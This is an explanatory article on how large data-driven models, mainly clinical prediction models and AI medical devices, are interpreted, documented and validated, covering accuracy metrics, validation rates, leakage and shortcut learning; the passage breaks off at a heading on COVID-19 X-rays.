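# Interpreting, documenting and validating large data-driven models in high-stakes use

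## What it means to interpret, document and validate a model

A data-driven model is a rule for turning inputs into outputs, with its details set by data rather than by a programmer. Hospitals use such models to estimate which patients will get worse, insurers to set premiums, and governments to select applications for closer review. Some models are small enough to write on an index card. Much larger ones include general-purpose models, such as large language models, which developers train on broad data and people use for many tasks. A use is high-stakes when a wrong output can cause someone to lose their life, health, liberty, livelihood or a large sum of money.

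Someone deciding whether to rely on a model can try to understand it, read its makers' documentation, or test it. A common complaint is that interpretation, documentation and validation lag behind the development of new models. This complaint is hard to assess, partly because people use words like "interpretable", "validated" and "accurate" to mean several different things.

### How people fit and test a model

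Take a short risk score. A team collects the records of past patients, with a few measurements for each and a note of who died. It then picks a form for the rule, often logistic regression, which adds up the measurements with a weight on each and squeezes the total into a probability between 0 and 1:

risk = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = b₀ + b₁ × age + b₂ × blood pressure + b₃ × lab value

Fitting means searching for the four numbers, b₀ to b₃, that make the recorded outcomes most probable. A doctor can see that the weight on age is positive, work out how much ten more years add, and object if a sign looks wrong.

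A neural network works the same way but with many more numbers. It consists of layers of small units, each of which takes a weighted sum of the outputs of earlier units and passes it through a simple curve. The weights, also called parameters, can number many billions. During training, a program compares the network's output with the right answer, works out which way to shift each weight to reduce the error, shifts all the weights slightly and repeats. A language model is a neural network trained mainly to predict the next word, or fragment of a word, in a text. Developers usually train it further on example answers, human ratings or tasks with checkable solutions.

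A large neural network is hard to interpret mainly because each weight means very little alone, though reading ten billion numbers at one a second would also take about 317 years. Each weight in the risk score applies to a named quantity, whereas a weight in a neural network joins two unnamed units, and its effect depends on a great many other weights. RSSB, the British rail industry's safety body, draws the same contrast in *Machine learning validation challenge* between a rules-based system, which a reviewer can follow step by step, and a neural network, whose inner layers adjust in a way that gives no insight into which factors matter. A model can also be hard to interpret even when each of its parts is readable. *A Comprehensive Guide to Explainable AI* (2024) counts a decision tree (a chain of yes-or-no questions) as interpretable, but not a random forest, which pools the answers of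 many trees.

A model tends to look good on the data used to fit it. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)* (Collins, Dhiman and colleagues, 2024) demonstrates this with the records of 20,207 trauma patients. The models predicted death within 28 days from four real predictors, such as age and blood pressure, and ten that were pure noise. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, a model fitted to all the patients scored 0.815. Models fitted to small samples and tested on those same samples scored anywhere from 0.7 to just under 1. The small-sample models had fitted chance patterns in the data, which statisticians call overfitting.

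Validation therefore requires data other than the training data. Internal validation tests a model on held-out data from the same source as the training data. In k-fold cross-validation, analysts divide the records into k groups, fit the model on all but one, test it on the group left out, and repeat until they have tested it on every group. Collins and colleagues generally advise against the more familiar single random split, which wastes data when there is little and adds almost nothing when there is plenty. External validation tests a model on data from another place, period or population. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Its developers fitted it to data from 5,909 patients recruited between 1999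 and 2012, and researchers later tested it on 894 women recruited between 2015 and 2019.

### Measuring accuracy

Suppose that 40 of a hospital's 1,000 patients have a disease. A model gives each patient a probability, and staff receive an alert when it passes a threshold, as in the systems that some hospitals run for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Sensitivity is the share of sick patients who trigger an alert. Specificity is the share of healthy patients who do not. With a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 90%, the patients divide as follows:

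| | Disease | No disease | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 24 | 96 | 120 |
| No alert | 16 | 864 | 880 |
| Total | 40 | 960 | 1,000 |

Positive predictive value is the share of alerts that are correct, which here is 24 out of 120, or one in five. It is low despite a specificity of 90% because healthy patients outnumber sick ones by 24 to one, so false alerts for a tenth of the healthy patients outnumber the true alerts. On a ward where 400 of 1,000 patients had the disease, the same sensitivity and specificity would give 240 true alerts and 60 false ones, and four alerts in five would be correct. A model's positive predictive value therefore depends on the population in which it is used. Accuracy, the share of all patients whom the model classifies correctly, is misleading in this example because the model scores 88.8%, while a model that never raised an alert would score 96%.

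Unlike all these figures, the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not depend on where staff set the threshold. It is the probability that the model scores a random sick patient above a random healthy one. A value of 0.5 means the ranking is no better than chance, and 1 means it is perfect. The 1,000 patients form 40 × 960 = 38,400 pairs of one sick and one healthy patient, and the AUROC is the share of these pairs that the model ranks correctly, with ties counting half.

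A model that ranks patients well can still give them the wrong probabilities. Calibration is agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. If a model is well calibrated, about 20 of every 100 patients with a predicted risk of 20% will have the disease. The crudest check compares averages, so in this hospital the mean predicted risk should be close to 4%. A model can pass that check and still be too extreme, with predicted risks that are too high for the patients ranked highest and too low for those ranked lowest.

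Van Calster and colleagues argue that good ranking and calibration cannot justify using a model for medical decisions until someone weighs false positives against false negatives. For ADNEX, doctors often recommend advanced surgery when the probability of cancer is at least 10%, which means accepting up to nine unnecessary advanced operations for each necessary one. Clinicians from different countries set the threshold anywhere from 5% (up to 19 unnecessary operations per necessary one) to 40% (up to three for every two).

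Net benefit applies this exchange rate by subtracting the false alerts, weighted by t / (1 − t), from the true ones, where t is the threshold. If the hospital's doctors would accept nine false alarms per true one (t = 10%), the model's net benefit is 24 − 96/9, or about 13 per 1,000 patients. Treating nobody scores 0 and treating everybody scores about −67, so using the model is better than either. If the doctors would accept only three false alarms for every two true ones (t = 40%), the same alerts score 24 − 64 = −40, and the patients would be better off without the model.

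### Interpretability, documentation, verification and validation

Interpretability has no settled definition, as *An Interpretable Deep Learning Model for General Insurance Pricing* (2025) acknowledges, though actuaries widely accept linear models and standard decision trees as interpretable. *A Categorisation of Post-hoc Explanations for Predictive Models* (2019) follows the AI researcher Tim Miller in defining it as the degree to which a human can understand the cause of a decision. It is more useful to define it slightly more strictly, as the degree to which people can correctly say why a model gives its outputs. "Correctly" matters because people can feel that they understand a model and be wrong. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) similarly quotes the researchers Jacovi and Goldberg, who say that a method's inherent interpretability is "merely a claim that needs to be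 verified".

A post hoc explanation is an account of a model's output that a separate method, or the model itself, produces after training. LIME and SHAP, two popular methods, estimate how much each input contributed to a given output. A chatbot's answer to "why did you say that?" also counts. Such explanations can be false, and they can be produced for a model whose workings nobody can follow and that nobody has tested.

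Documentation is the written record of a model's data, training, intended use, test results and known limits.

Engineers distinguish verification from validation. Verification checks that a system meets its specification, or that "The system was built right" (*Verification (glossary)* in SEBoK, an online handbook of systems engineering). Validation gathers evidence that a model does what its intended use requires, or that "The right system was built" (SEBoK, *Validation (glossary)*). A supplier can verify a system against the client's written specification, but nobody can validate it without knowing the user and the setting (NIST's *Outline*, 2025, a plan for a testing standard from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology).

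Medical researchers use "validation" more loosely, for almost any test of a model's predictions. Collins and colleagues object that the word suggests the model has passed, though many models that have undergone some validation perform badly. Performance varies with place and time, and in their view no study can prove a model valid everywhere. It makes more sense to ask where someone tested the model, for what use, and how well it performed.

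A model can have any one of these properties without the others. The following cases come mostly from medicine, where the records are good.

An interpretable model still needs validation, because being able to read its rule doesn't show how well it will work in another country. *An interpretable mortality prediction model for COVID-19 patients* (2020) presented a simple decision rule that used three blood markers, based on samples from 485 patients in the region of Wuhan. The paper claimed more than 90% accuracy in predicting deaths over ten days ahead. The rule also agreed with medical knowledge, since one of the markers rises when tissue breaks down. *Prognostic value of serum/plasma neurofilament light chain for COVID‐19‐associated mortality* later reported that the rule failed in a group of Dutch patients. That paper also presented a new model that used the same markers plus age and sex.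 The new model reached an AUROC of 0.91 in the training group and 0.88 at the earliest time point in a second group, but only 0.60 in a third, where the margin of error included pure chance.

A model can be documented without being validated. *Machine learning, whole genome sequencing, and Mendelian randomization* fitted a decision tree to data from 143 COVID-19 patients and openly reported that all of them came from one source, so there was no external validation. The tree is also readable. An untested neural network with an equally candid record would be documented, but neither interpreted nor validated.

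A model can pass verification but fail validation. Suppose that a hospital's specification for a tumour model requires an AUROC of at least 0.90. ADNEX reached 0.91 in its external test. Van Calster and colleagues point out that dividing all its probabilities by 100 would not change the AUROC, because the patients' ranking would stay the same. The altered model would still meet the specification, but its low probabilities would steer even a woman at extremely high risk away from the operation she needs. An uninterpretable model could pass verification in the same way.

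A model can be validated without being interpretable. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, reported the final results of MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to breast screening with or without AI support. The software marked suspicious areas and gave each examination a risk score, which determined whether one or two radiologists read it. Sensitivity was 80.5% with the software and 73.8% with the standard reading by two radiologists, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* also highlights 12% fewer interval cancers, meaning cancers that surface between screening rounds. That difference could easily be due to chance, though the trial did show that the interval cancer rate was not appreciably worse with the software.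 These results would hold even if no radiologist could explain why a given image scored high. They are evidence about radiologists using this software in Swedish screening, and only limited evidence about the software alone.

In *Beyond Explainability*, Ken-Dror Feldman and Benoliel (2025) classify systems by whether they are valid and whether they are explainable, and argue that regulators should rely on validation where explanation is not feasible. It is disputed whether testing can substitute for understanding.

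### What makes a use high-stakes

The stakes depend on how a model is used rather than on the model itself. The same language model can suggest a dinner menu or a drug dose. The size of the possible loss matters most, but whether anyone will notice the error and whether anyone can undo it matter nearly as much.

Even within a single use, such as breast screening, errors can differ in how quickly they come to light. A false positive is distressing but is discovered quickly, when the woman comes back for further assessment and learns that she does not have cancer. A missed cancer may stay hidden until symptoms appear, and the MASAI team had to follow participants for two years to count such cases. Some errors are never discovered, as when a bank turns down a borrower who would have repaid.

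MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, describes how the British government relied on a voice-recognition tool to detect fraud in a spoken exam taken by visa applicants. Officials did not understand how high the tool's error rate was, and undertrained employees checked the flagged recordings. The government cancelled thousands of visas and deported people in error. As in the example of the 1,000 patients, if cheats are a small minority, even a fairly specific tool can flag more honest candidates than dishonest ones. The case also suggests that having a person review a model's output does not lower the stakes much if that person cannot recognise a mistake.

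### Three claims about checking

The complaint that checking lags behind building combines three claims, which need different evidence:

1. People check fewer models than they build.
2. The checks they do carry out are weaker than they look.
3. The methods of checking do not scale to the largest models.

Unchecked models do harm only when they are used, so the relevant number is how many are in use. Collins and colleagues cite more than 600 prognostic models for COVID-19 alone, but they also say that very few prediction models reach routine clinical practice. Some models may go unchecked for reasons that have nothing to do with scientific ability. MITRE's *We're Not Done Yet* describes government agencies that cannot properly check the models they buy because the vendors keep the workings proprietary.

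The claim about weak checks could be true even if every model had passed a test. Researchers can examine it by running models with good published scores on new patients or in new places, as they did with the Wuhan rule. If most models kept their scores, the claim would be wrong.

Whether the claim about scale holds depends on the method. NIST's planners write that formal verification, mathematical proof that a system meets its specification, is "not generally achievable" for large models, and that their complexity makes individual outputs hard to trace. A trial like MASAI, however, needs roughly the same number of women however many parameters the software has, because the software has one job in one setting. General-purpose models have no such fixed job, and NIST warns of a combinatorial explosion in the situations that evaluators might want to cover. So the claim may well hold for proof,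 for reading the weights and for testing models with many uses, but not for trials of a single narrow use.

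## How fast models are built and how many are checked

The best counts come from medicine, where researchers publish many of the models they build. A clinical prediction model uses two or more measurements to estimate a patient's chance of having or developing a condition. Arshi, Wynants and colleagues (2025), in *Number of Publications on New Clinical Prediction Models*, estimated that researchers had published about 248,000 articles reporting new models of this kind by 2024.

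### Published clinical models

Arshi and colleagues could not read every candidate paper. Their search of two medical databases for 1995 to 2020 returned 5,727,643 records, so they drew 410 at random from each year, or 10,660 in all. Of these, 222 developed a model. They scaled this up with the formula

development articles = (articles found / records screened) × search hits × (1 / search sensitivity)

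where search sensitivity, 98.2%, is the share of relevant papers that the search catches. Putting the pooled figures into the formula gives about 121,000. The team's own estimate for those years is higher, at 147,714, because they weighted each year by its number of hits, and the years with more hits also had a larger share of model papers. The margin of error runs from about 125,000 to 170,000.

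The other 100,000 or so articles fall in years the team did not sample. To estimate these, they fitted a curve in which output grows by a constant percentage each year, then extended it back to 1950 and forward to 2024. The total of 248,000 is therefore much less certain than 147,714, since it would not reflect a change of pace after 2020. Arshi and colleagues think they probably undercounted, because they covered only articles in English and used search terms from before machine learning became popular. They also counted articles, and one article can present several models.

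The same sample contained 48 external validation articles, which tested a model on a different population or a later period. That scales up to about 36,000 such articles for 1995 to 2020, or roughly one for every four development articles. Researchers tested some models many times and most not at all, so this ratio doesn't mean that they validated one model in four.

Reviewers who drew their samples in different ways found similar rates of external validation by the models' own builders. In Arshi and colleagues' sample, 14 of the 109 articles that used regression included external validation (13%). Dhiman, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Sample size requirements are not being considered in studies developing prediction models*, sampled one month, July 2020, and found that 19 of 119 did (16%). Yang, Kors and colleagues (2022), in *Trends in the conduct and reporting of clinical prediction model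 development*, reviewed 579 models built on electronic health records and found that the builders had externally validated 69 in the same paper (12%).

Yang and colleagues' search also found 4 new models from 2009 and 173 from 2019. Between 2009–2014 and 2015–2019, the number of new models with an external test in the same paper rose from 14 to 55, while the number without one rose from 121 to 389. Testing therefore grew slightly faster than building, and the share of models with a test rose from 10% to 12%. That share matters to a doctor who picks up a random new model, but the growing number of models without a test matters more to anyone hoping to work through the backlog.

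These figures leave out later tests by other teams, which also seem to be uncommon. Arshi and colleagues cite a study of 127 models from before 2010, in which a model had only a 16% chance of external validation within five years. Incomplete reporting is one obstacle, because outsiders cannot test a model they cannot reconstruct. For about half of the regression models in Yang and colleagues' review, the paper did not present the complete final model. Only 2 of the 25 neural networks came with a complete version, such as an online tool or the code.

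Reviews of single fields can follow each model through the later literature, and they sometimes give a better picture. Medlock, Vivat and colleagues (2026), in *End-of-life prognostic models in advanced cancer*, identified 77 models that predict death within a year or less. Researchers had externally validated 35 of them (45%). This share is somewhat inflated because 11 of the 35 entered the review only through a validation study, and the papers that introduced them apparently fell outside the review's scope. Without those 11, the share is 24 of 66 (36%).

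External validation studies are also concentrated on a few models. The Palliative Prognostic Index had 16 across 10 countries, while 22 of the 35 validated models had only one, in one country. Medlock and colleagues found no study of whether using any of the 77 models changed doctors' decisions or patients' outcomes.

Other fields look worse. *Prediction models for mortality in patients with sepsis* (Lei, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) found 235 models in 84 studies, 18 of which included external validation. Thirty-six of the studies used versions of the same public database of intensive-care records, so many of these models probably learned from overlapping groups of patients. *Machine Learning for Live-Birth Prediction After IVF/ICSI From Structured Clinical Data* (Shahzad, Khan and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 48 studies of fertility treatment and found no evidence that any model had improved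 care. Models tested only internally had an average AUROC of 0.814, compared with 0.756 for models tested on data from a later period or another clinic, though that difference could be due to chance.

Not all of these models are worth validating. Dhiman and colleagues could calculate the minimum number of patients needed for 94 of the models they reviewed, and 69 of those (73%) had been developed with too few. Lei and colleagues judged that 64 of the 84 studies they reviewed had a high risk of bias in model development. External tests of such models would mostly confirm that they are poor. Arshi and colleagues want researchers to build fewer models and evaluate more of the existing ones, partly because the number of new models makes the decent ones harder to find. That seems right, but researchers would have to choose which models to test, and the overall validation rate could be low even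 if they chose well.

### Medical devices

Regulators' lists are closer to practice than journals are, because a company that seeks permission to sell a model presumably expects someone to use it. *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (Alshahrani, 2026) counted 1,614 authorisations up to June 2026 on the *AI-Enabled Medical Devices List* published by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The FDA authorised 18 such devices in 2016 and 335 in 2025. Growth averaged about 35% a year, a doubling roughly every 2.3 years. New versions of a product count separately, and grouping them leaves 1,195 distinct devices. About a quarter of the entries are ultrasound machines, scanners and other imaging equipment with built-in AI functions.

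About 96% of the authorisations came through the 510(k) route, in which the maker shows that a device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market. A new kind of device with low to moderate risk can go through the De Novo route, in which the maker must show that the device itself is safe and effective. The FDA has granted 40 De Novo requests for AI devices. Alshahrani found that 22 of them created product categories in which the FDA later cleared 181 more devices through 510(k). *FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence Medical Devices in Orthopaedic Surgery* found that 22.8% of AI devices for orthopaedic surgery had no reported clinical testing and relied on their similarity to earlier devices.

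The share of devices with published evidence depends heavily on what counts as evidence. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* covered 691 devices of all kinds, and *FDA Approval of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Devices in Radiology* covered 717 radiology devices with public documents. Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, looked for registered trials and the resulting papers.

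| Evidence | Share of devices | Devices reviewed |
|---|---|---|
| Some details of a study | 53% | 691, up to 2023 |
| Prospective testing (on new cases rather than stored records) | 5% | 717 in radiology, up to June 2024 |
| A registered trial | 2.5% | 1,357, up to December 2025 |
| A peer-reviewed paper from such a trial | 0.9% | the same 1,357 |
| A trial of outcomes such as death, serious illness or readmission | 0.2% | the same 1,357 |

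The figures from Abulibdeh and colleagues are best read as minimums. They found registered trials through links in the FDA's summaries, so they could easily have missed a trial that a university hospital started after the device was on sale. However, they class 4 of the 34 registered trials as retrospective, meaning that those trials used existing records.

Makers may also have run tests that they never published. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism* cites a review of 903 devices in which 24% had no clinical performance study. *Benefit-Risk Reporting* found no study details for 47% of devices, but the two reviews covered different sets of devices. An unpublished test does little to help a doctor decide whether to trust a device, but the regulator may have seen it.

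Not every device needs a trial that counts deaths. The 0.2% figure includes devices for which such a trial would be odd, such as software that removes noise from scans. The 5% figure for prospective testing is more worrying, because nearly any device that reads medical images could be tried on new patients at modest cost. Only 8% of the radiology devices were tested with a human user, even though radiologists will usually act on the output.

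### General-purpose models

Tests of general-purpose models become less useful as the models improve. Developers and outside groups compare these models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a set scoring method. Running another model through an existing benchmark is fairly easy, so a new model can be released with dozens of scores. But once the best models solve nearly every task in a benchmark, it can no longer distinguish between them or measure the limits of their abilities. FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI, reached that point within 14 months.

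METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, grades tasks by how long they take a skilled person. Only 5 of the 228 tasks in its suite take 16 hours or longer. A model that solved three of those five would score 60%, but its true success rate on tasks of that kind could plausibly be anywhere from 15% to 95%. More tasks would narrow the range, but timing one person on each of 100 new tasks of this length would take at least 1,600 hours of skilled work. As models manage longer tasks, testing them this way takes more work per task, which is one way checking can fall behind building.

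A saturated benchmark is still evidence that models can do the tasks it contains, provided its answer key is sound. But even a new benchmark would not validate a model for a particular high-stakes use. A hospital that wants a language model to summarise patients' records needs to know how often the summaries omit an allergy, and scores in mathematics or programming are almost no help in estimating that. The hospital could run its own trial, but the MASAI trial of breast screening needed two years of follow-up, and a developer might well replace a language model before a trial of that length ended. The results would then apply only partly to the new version.

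### Counting the models in use

All these figures cover models that have been built, published, released or cleared for sale. Few clinical prediction models reach routine practice, so the danger depends on how many decisions rely on models that nobody has tested for that use in a comparable setting, rather than on how many models exist.

Even a count of the models in use could mislead. Suppose a hospital runs six models and has tested only one of them on its own patients. That model makes 9,000 predictions a year, and the other five make 200 each. Untested models are then 83% of the total but make only 10% of the predictions. If the busy model were the only untested one, the figures would be 17% of models and 90% of predictions. A better measure is the share of predictions that come from unchecked models, with more weight on predictions where an error would do more harm.

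No one seems to have measured this share across a health system, let alone across finance or public administration. Arshi and colleagues have published a plan to follow up a sample of models and find out what proportion reach clinical practice, which would give part of the answer. Alshahrani stresses that the FDA's list records authorisations rather than use. Surveys of whether hospitals check their models come closest to measuring the share, but they count hospitals rather than predictions.

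Without that measurement, the published counts may exaggerate the danger, since hospitals could be adopting mainly the minority of models with good evidence. That is plausible for the best-known clinical scores, but much less so for software that a hospital receives as part of a larger purchase, where no doctor compared the evidence before choosing it. The counts may also understate the danger, because risk scores built by hospitals or used by insurers, banks and government agencies often appear in neither the medical journals nor the FDA's list.

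In December, ECRI (2026), an American non-profit that evaluates medical devices, announced an FDA contract to track how AI devices perform in hospitals. Its chief executive said that hospitals are adopting these devices faster than anyone can track how much they help patients. ECRI has an interest in saying so because it is being paid to measure them, but the FDA would have little reason to commission the work if it already had the data. ECRI plans to analyse 12 months of performance data from participating hospitals and publish the results. The project covers only AI-enabled medical devices, and hospitals that volunteer may well check their models more carefully than others do.

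## Why a good score on held-out data can mislead

Only about one in seven teams that publish a new clinical model also test it on patients from elsewhere, so the evidence for most models is a score on held-out data from the same source as the training data. Leakage and shortcuts can make that score much too high. Underspecification can make the score misleading even when it is correct, because many other models would have had the same score but made quite different predictions for individual patients.

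### What a held-out score estimates

Analysts often have to choose between versions of a model, such as networks of different sizes. They need a third part of the data for that choice, separate from the training and test parts. If they used the test part, they would pick whichever version happened to suit the test patients, and its score would be too high.

In cross-validation with ten folds, or groups, analysts average the scores of ten models, each fitted to 90% of the records. They usually release an eleventh model, fitted to all the records, which has no test score of its own. The average describes the choice of inputs, model form and fitting procedure rather than the released model.

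Both designs give a fair estimate for new patients if the test records did not influence the model and the new patients resemble the ones in the test records. Analysts can easily let test records influence a model by accident. They also can't learn how another hospital's patients differ by dividing up one hospital's records, however carefully they do it.

### Leakage

Leakage is information in training or testing that inflates the score but would not be available in real use. The textbook *The Elements of Statistical Learning* has an example in which leakage makes pure noise look predictable. Suppose a team has samples from 50 patients, half of them sick, and measures 5,000 genes in each. None of the genes is related to the disease, so no model could beat 50% accuracy on new patients. The team picks the 100 genes that correlate most strongly with the disease across all 50 patients, and only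 then runs cross-validation on a classifier that uses those 100.

With 50 patients, the correlation between an irrelevant gene and the disease is typically within about 0.14 of zero. But among 5,000 such genes, about 100 will have a correlation stronger than 0.33 in either direction by chance, and the team picks those. In each round of cross-validation, the classifier learns that high values of a certain gene go with the disease. The held-out patients seem to confirm this because the team chose the gene partly for how well it fitted those same patients. The average chosen gene differs between the sick and the healthy by only about 0.8 standard deviations, but a simple total of all 100 differs by about eight, so cross-validation would show almost perfect accuracy.

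The team can fix this by repeating the selection inside every fold, using only that fold's training patients. The estimate then falls back to about 50%. With ten folds, the team runs the selection ten times instead of once, which takes very little computing time.

Stanford University's *K-fold cross-validation*, a page of course notes, has a milder version with 200 people and 20 genes selected from 1,000. If those genes were also noise, the same kind of calculation would give an apparent accuracy of about 75%. The error is smaller because there are more people and fewer genes to choose from, but it is more dangerous because 75% is believable, unlike 100%.

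Statisticians don't fully agree on whether analysts must always leave samples out before selecting predictors. *On the cross-validation bias due to unsupervised preprocessing* (2019) quotes a textbook's rule that they must, but disputes the textbook's exception for screening that ignores the outcome, such as keeping the 1,000 predictors that vary most.

Combining selection with cross-validation incorrectly is an understandable mistake. *A Case Study* describes a researcher who had 150 samples and about 10,000 predictors, and who wanted an accuracy of at least 80%. The best result from a broad search with cross-validation was just under 60%. The project later became a warning against this mistake.

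Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, sort leakage into eight types:

| Type | How it happens |
|---|---|
| No test set | Researchers score the model on the records they fitted it to. |
| Joint preparation | They fill gaps or balance the groups before splitting the data. If they balance the groups by copying rare cases, copies can land on both sides of the split. |
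| Joint selection | They use all the records to choose the predictors, as in the gene example. |
| Duplicates | The same record appears in both the training and the test set. |
| Illegitimate predictors | The model uses something that gives the answer away, such as blood-pressure drugs as a predictor of high blood pressure. |
| Wrong order in time | Some test records are older than the training records, so the model has learned from the future. |
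| Related records | Records from one patient, such as several tissue images, fall on both sides of the split. |
| Unrepresentative test set | Researchers leave out hard cases, such as borderline autism, or test in one place and make claims about others. |

Some of these are plain mistakes, but whether others are depends on what the model is for. Having images from one patient in both the training and test sets would be harmless if doctors only wanted to monitor patients already in the training data. Deciding whether a predictor is legitimate, such as antibiotic orders in a model meant to warn of sepsis, takes knowledge of the field. Duplicates are especially worrying for language models because their training text may contain the test questions.

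To find out how widespread leakage is, Kapoor and Narayanan gathered papers in which researchers had reported errors in their own fields. They found 22 papers, which covered 17 fields and 294 affected studies. The latest count on the Princeton University web page they maintain, *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, is from May 2024 and includes 41 papers from 30 fields, with 648 affected studies.

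That total is a minimum, and it gives little idea of how common leakage is. The number of studies examined is available for 20 of the 41 papers, and in those the reviewers found problems in 560 of 1,014 studies (55%). One review of legal prediction accounts for 156 of the 560, and without it the share is 48%. Even 48% is probably too high for science in general, because people tend to review a field when they already suspect a problem. But most reviewers read only each study's paper, so they would have missed any error visible only in the code.

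The count also depends on judgement. Kapoor and Narayanan's 2022 preprint, *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, listed as affected all 62 studies in Roberts and colleagues' review of COVID-19 imaging models, whereas the 2024 table lists 16. The problems in those 16 included missing test sets, duplicates and unrepresentative test data. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that earlier researchers did not count an unrepresentative test set as leakage, but they include it because it too makes a model look better than it is.

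#### Civil war prediction

Kapoor and Narayanan measured how much leakage affects results in civil war prediction. Several political scientists had claimed that complex models, such as random forests, predict civil war much better than logistic regression. A search found 124 papers, of which 12 focused on predicting civil war, used separate training and test data, and came with complete code and data. Four of the 12 contained leakage, and they were the only ones that claimed complex models performed better. All four had appeared in leading journals.

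Three of the four papers had errors involving imputation, which means filling gaps in the data with estimates. One team filled the gaps in the training and test data together, so the estimates could carry information from one to the other. Two others misused a dataset that already had its gaps filled. The fourth team used predictors that were stand-ins for the outcome. After Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors, the complex models did no better than logistic regression in three papers, and in the other their lead in AUROC shrank from 0.14 to 0.01.

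Leakage also affected the logistic regressions, but the complex models gained more from it because they were better at picking up spurious patterns. Leakage can therefore make a model that nobody can interpret seem accurate enough to justify the loss of interpretability when it isn't.

Even without leakage, a small test set can produce an impressive score by luck. Nine of the 12 papers compared models without a margin of error or significance test. One team reported an AUROC of 0.85 on test data that included only 11 outbreaks of civil war. Kapoor and Narayanan calculated a 95% interval of 0.66 to 0.95 for that score.

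#### What it costs to catch leakage

Nobody could have found the four errors by reading the papers. Kapoor and Narayanan propose that researchers fill in an information sheet of 21 questions, which they found would have exposed the leakage in all four. Filling it in takes time and some expertise in machine learning, and an outsider can verify the answers only by running the code on the data. Journals often don't ask for code or data during peer review, and reviewers who receive them rarely have time to search for mistakes. *Introducing the REFORMS checklist for ML-based science*, a post on their blog AI Snake Oil, describes a cancer paper published in *Nature* in 2020 that had gathered more than 600 citations before anyone found the leakage in it.

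Companies and hospitals can also run the model on a small scale and compare its predictions with what happens. Leaked information is usually missing from live data, so a model that relied on it scores lower. In high-stakes use, staff would have to do this without acting on the predictions, and then wait for the outcomes. The wait could be a few days for sepsis or several years for child maltreatment, an area where Kapoor and Narayanan say leakage has led people to overestimate a model's performance.

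### Shortcuts

A shortcut is a cue that predicts the answer in the dataset but is unrelated to what the model is meant to detect. Cleanly separating training and held-out records does not expose a shortcut, because the cue predicts the answer equally well in both.

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained neural networks on chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and Mount Sinai Hospital in New York. They kept the images from a network of hospitals in Indiana for an external test. The three sources supplied 158,323 images in all, and no NIH or Mount Sinai patient appeared in both the training and the test data. Pneumonia was present in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images, but only 1.2% of the NIH images and 1.0% of the Indiana images.

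The networks achieved these AUROCs:

| Trained on | NIH test images | Mount Sinai test images | NIH and Mount Sinai test images pooled | Indiana images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | – | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | – | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The network trained on both sources scored 0.733 on NIH images and 0.805 on Mount Sinai images, but 0.931 on the two sets pooled. It could score higher on the pooled set because an X-ray contains clues about which hospital it came from, and the hospital strongly predicts pneumonia.

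Suppose a model ignores the lungs and ranks every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image. About 91% of the images with pneumonia come from Mount Sinai, and about 80% of the images without it come from NIH. If someone draws one image of each kind at random, the pneumonia image will be from Mount Sinai and the other from NIH about 73% of the time, and the model will rank that pair correctly. In another 25% of pairs, both images come from the same hospital, and these ties count half. The AUROC is therefore about 0.73 + 0.13 = 0.86. When Zech and colleagues tried such a model on their test images, it scored 0.861, higher than any score in the table except the 0.931.

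A network trained to recognise which hospital an image came from was right for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai images. One influential clue was the marker that shows the left or right side of the body.

Using the hospital as evidence would be reasonable if images from both hospitals arrived mixed together, because knowing the source would help to estimate the chance of pneumonia. But a doctor at Mount Sinai already knows which hospital her images come from and wants to know which of her own patients have pneumonia, so the relevant score for her is 0.805.

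To test whether the gap in pneumonia rates was the cause, Zech and colleagues assembled artificial groups of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, with pneumonia in 5% of each group overall. When both hospitals had the same rate, the network did about as well in Indiana as on the pooled test images. When pneumonia was roughly ten times as common at one hospital as at the other, the network's score improved on the pooled images but not in Indiana. This is good evidence for the shortcut, because the groups differed only in how the team divided the cases between the two hospitals.

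The external results are less precise. Only 39 of the Indiana images showed pneumonia, so the true value of the score reported as 0.815 could plausibly be anywhere from 0.745 to 0.885. The networks trained at a single hospital did clearly worse at the other training hospital, but their lower scores in Indiana could be due to chance. The three sources also used different methods to turn radiologists' written reports into labels, which may explain some of the drop.

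The same problem of interpretation comes up in *Accurate and intelligent diagnosis of pediatric pneumonia using X-ray images*, which compares four types of network on children's X-rays from two hospitals in China. On a public dataset from Guangzhou, the best network had an average F1 score (which combines sensitivity and positive predictive value) of 0.84. In the same experiments with images from Hainan, the average fell by as much as 0.19, and the score for viral pneumonia by as much as 0.32. The paper calls the good performance on public data "spurious". But the Hainan hospital also used tests for the germ responsible to classify cases, so the task there may have been harder, in addition to the patients being new.

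#### COVID-19 X-rays

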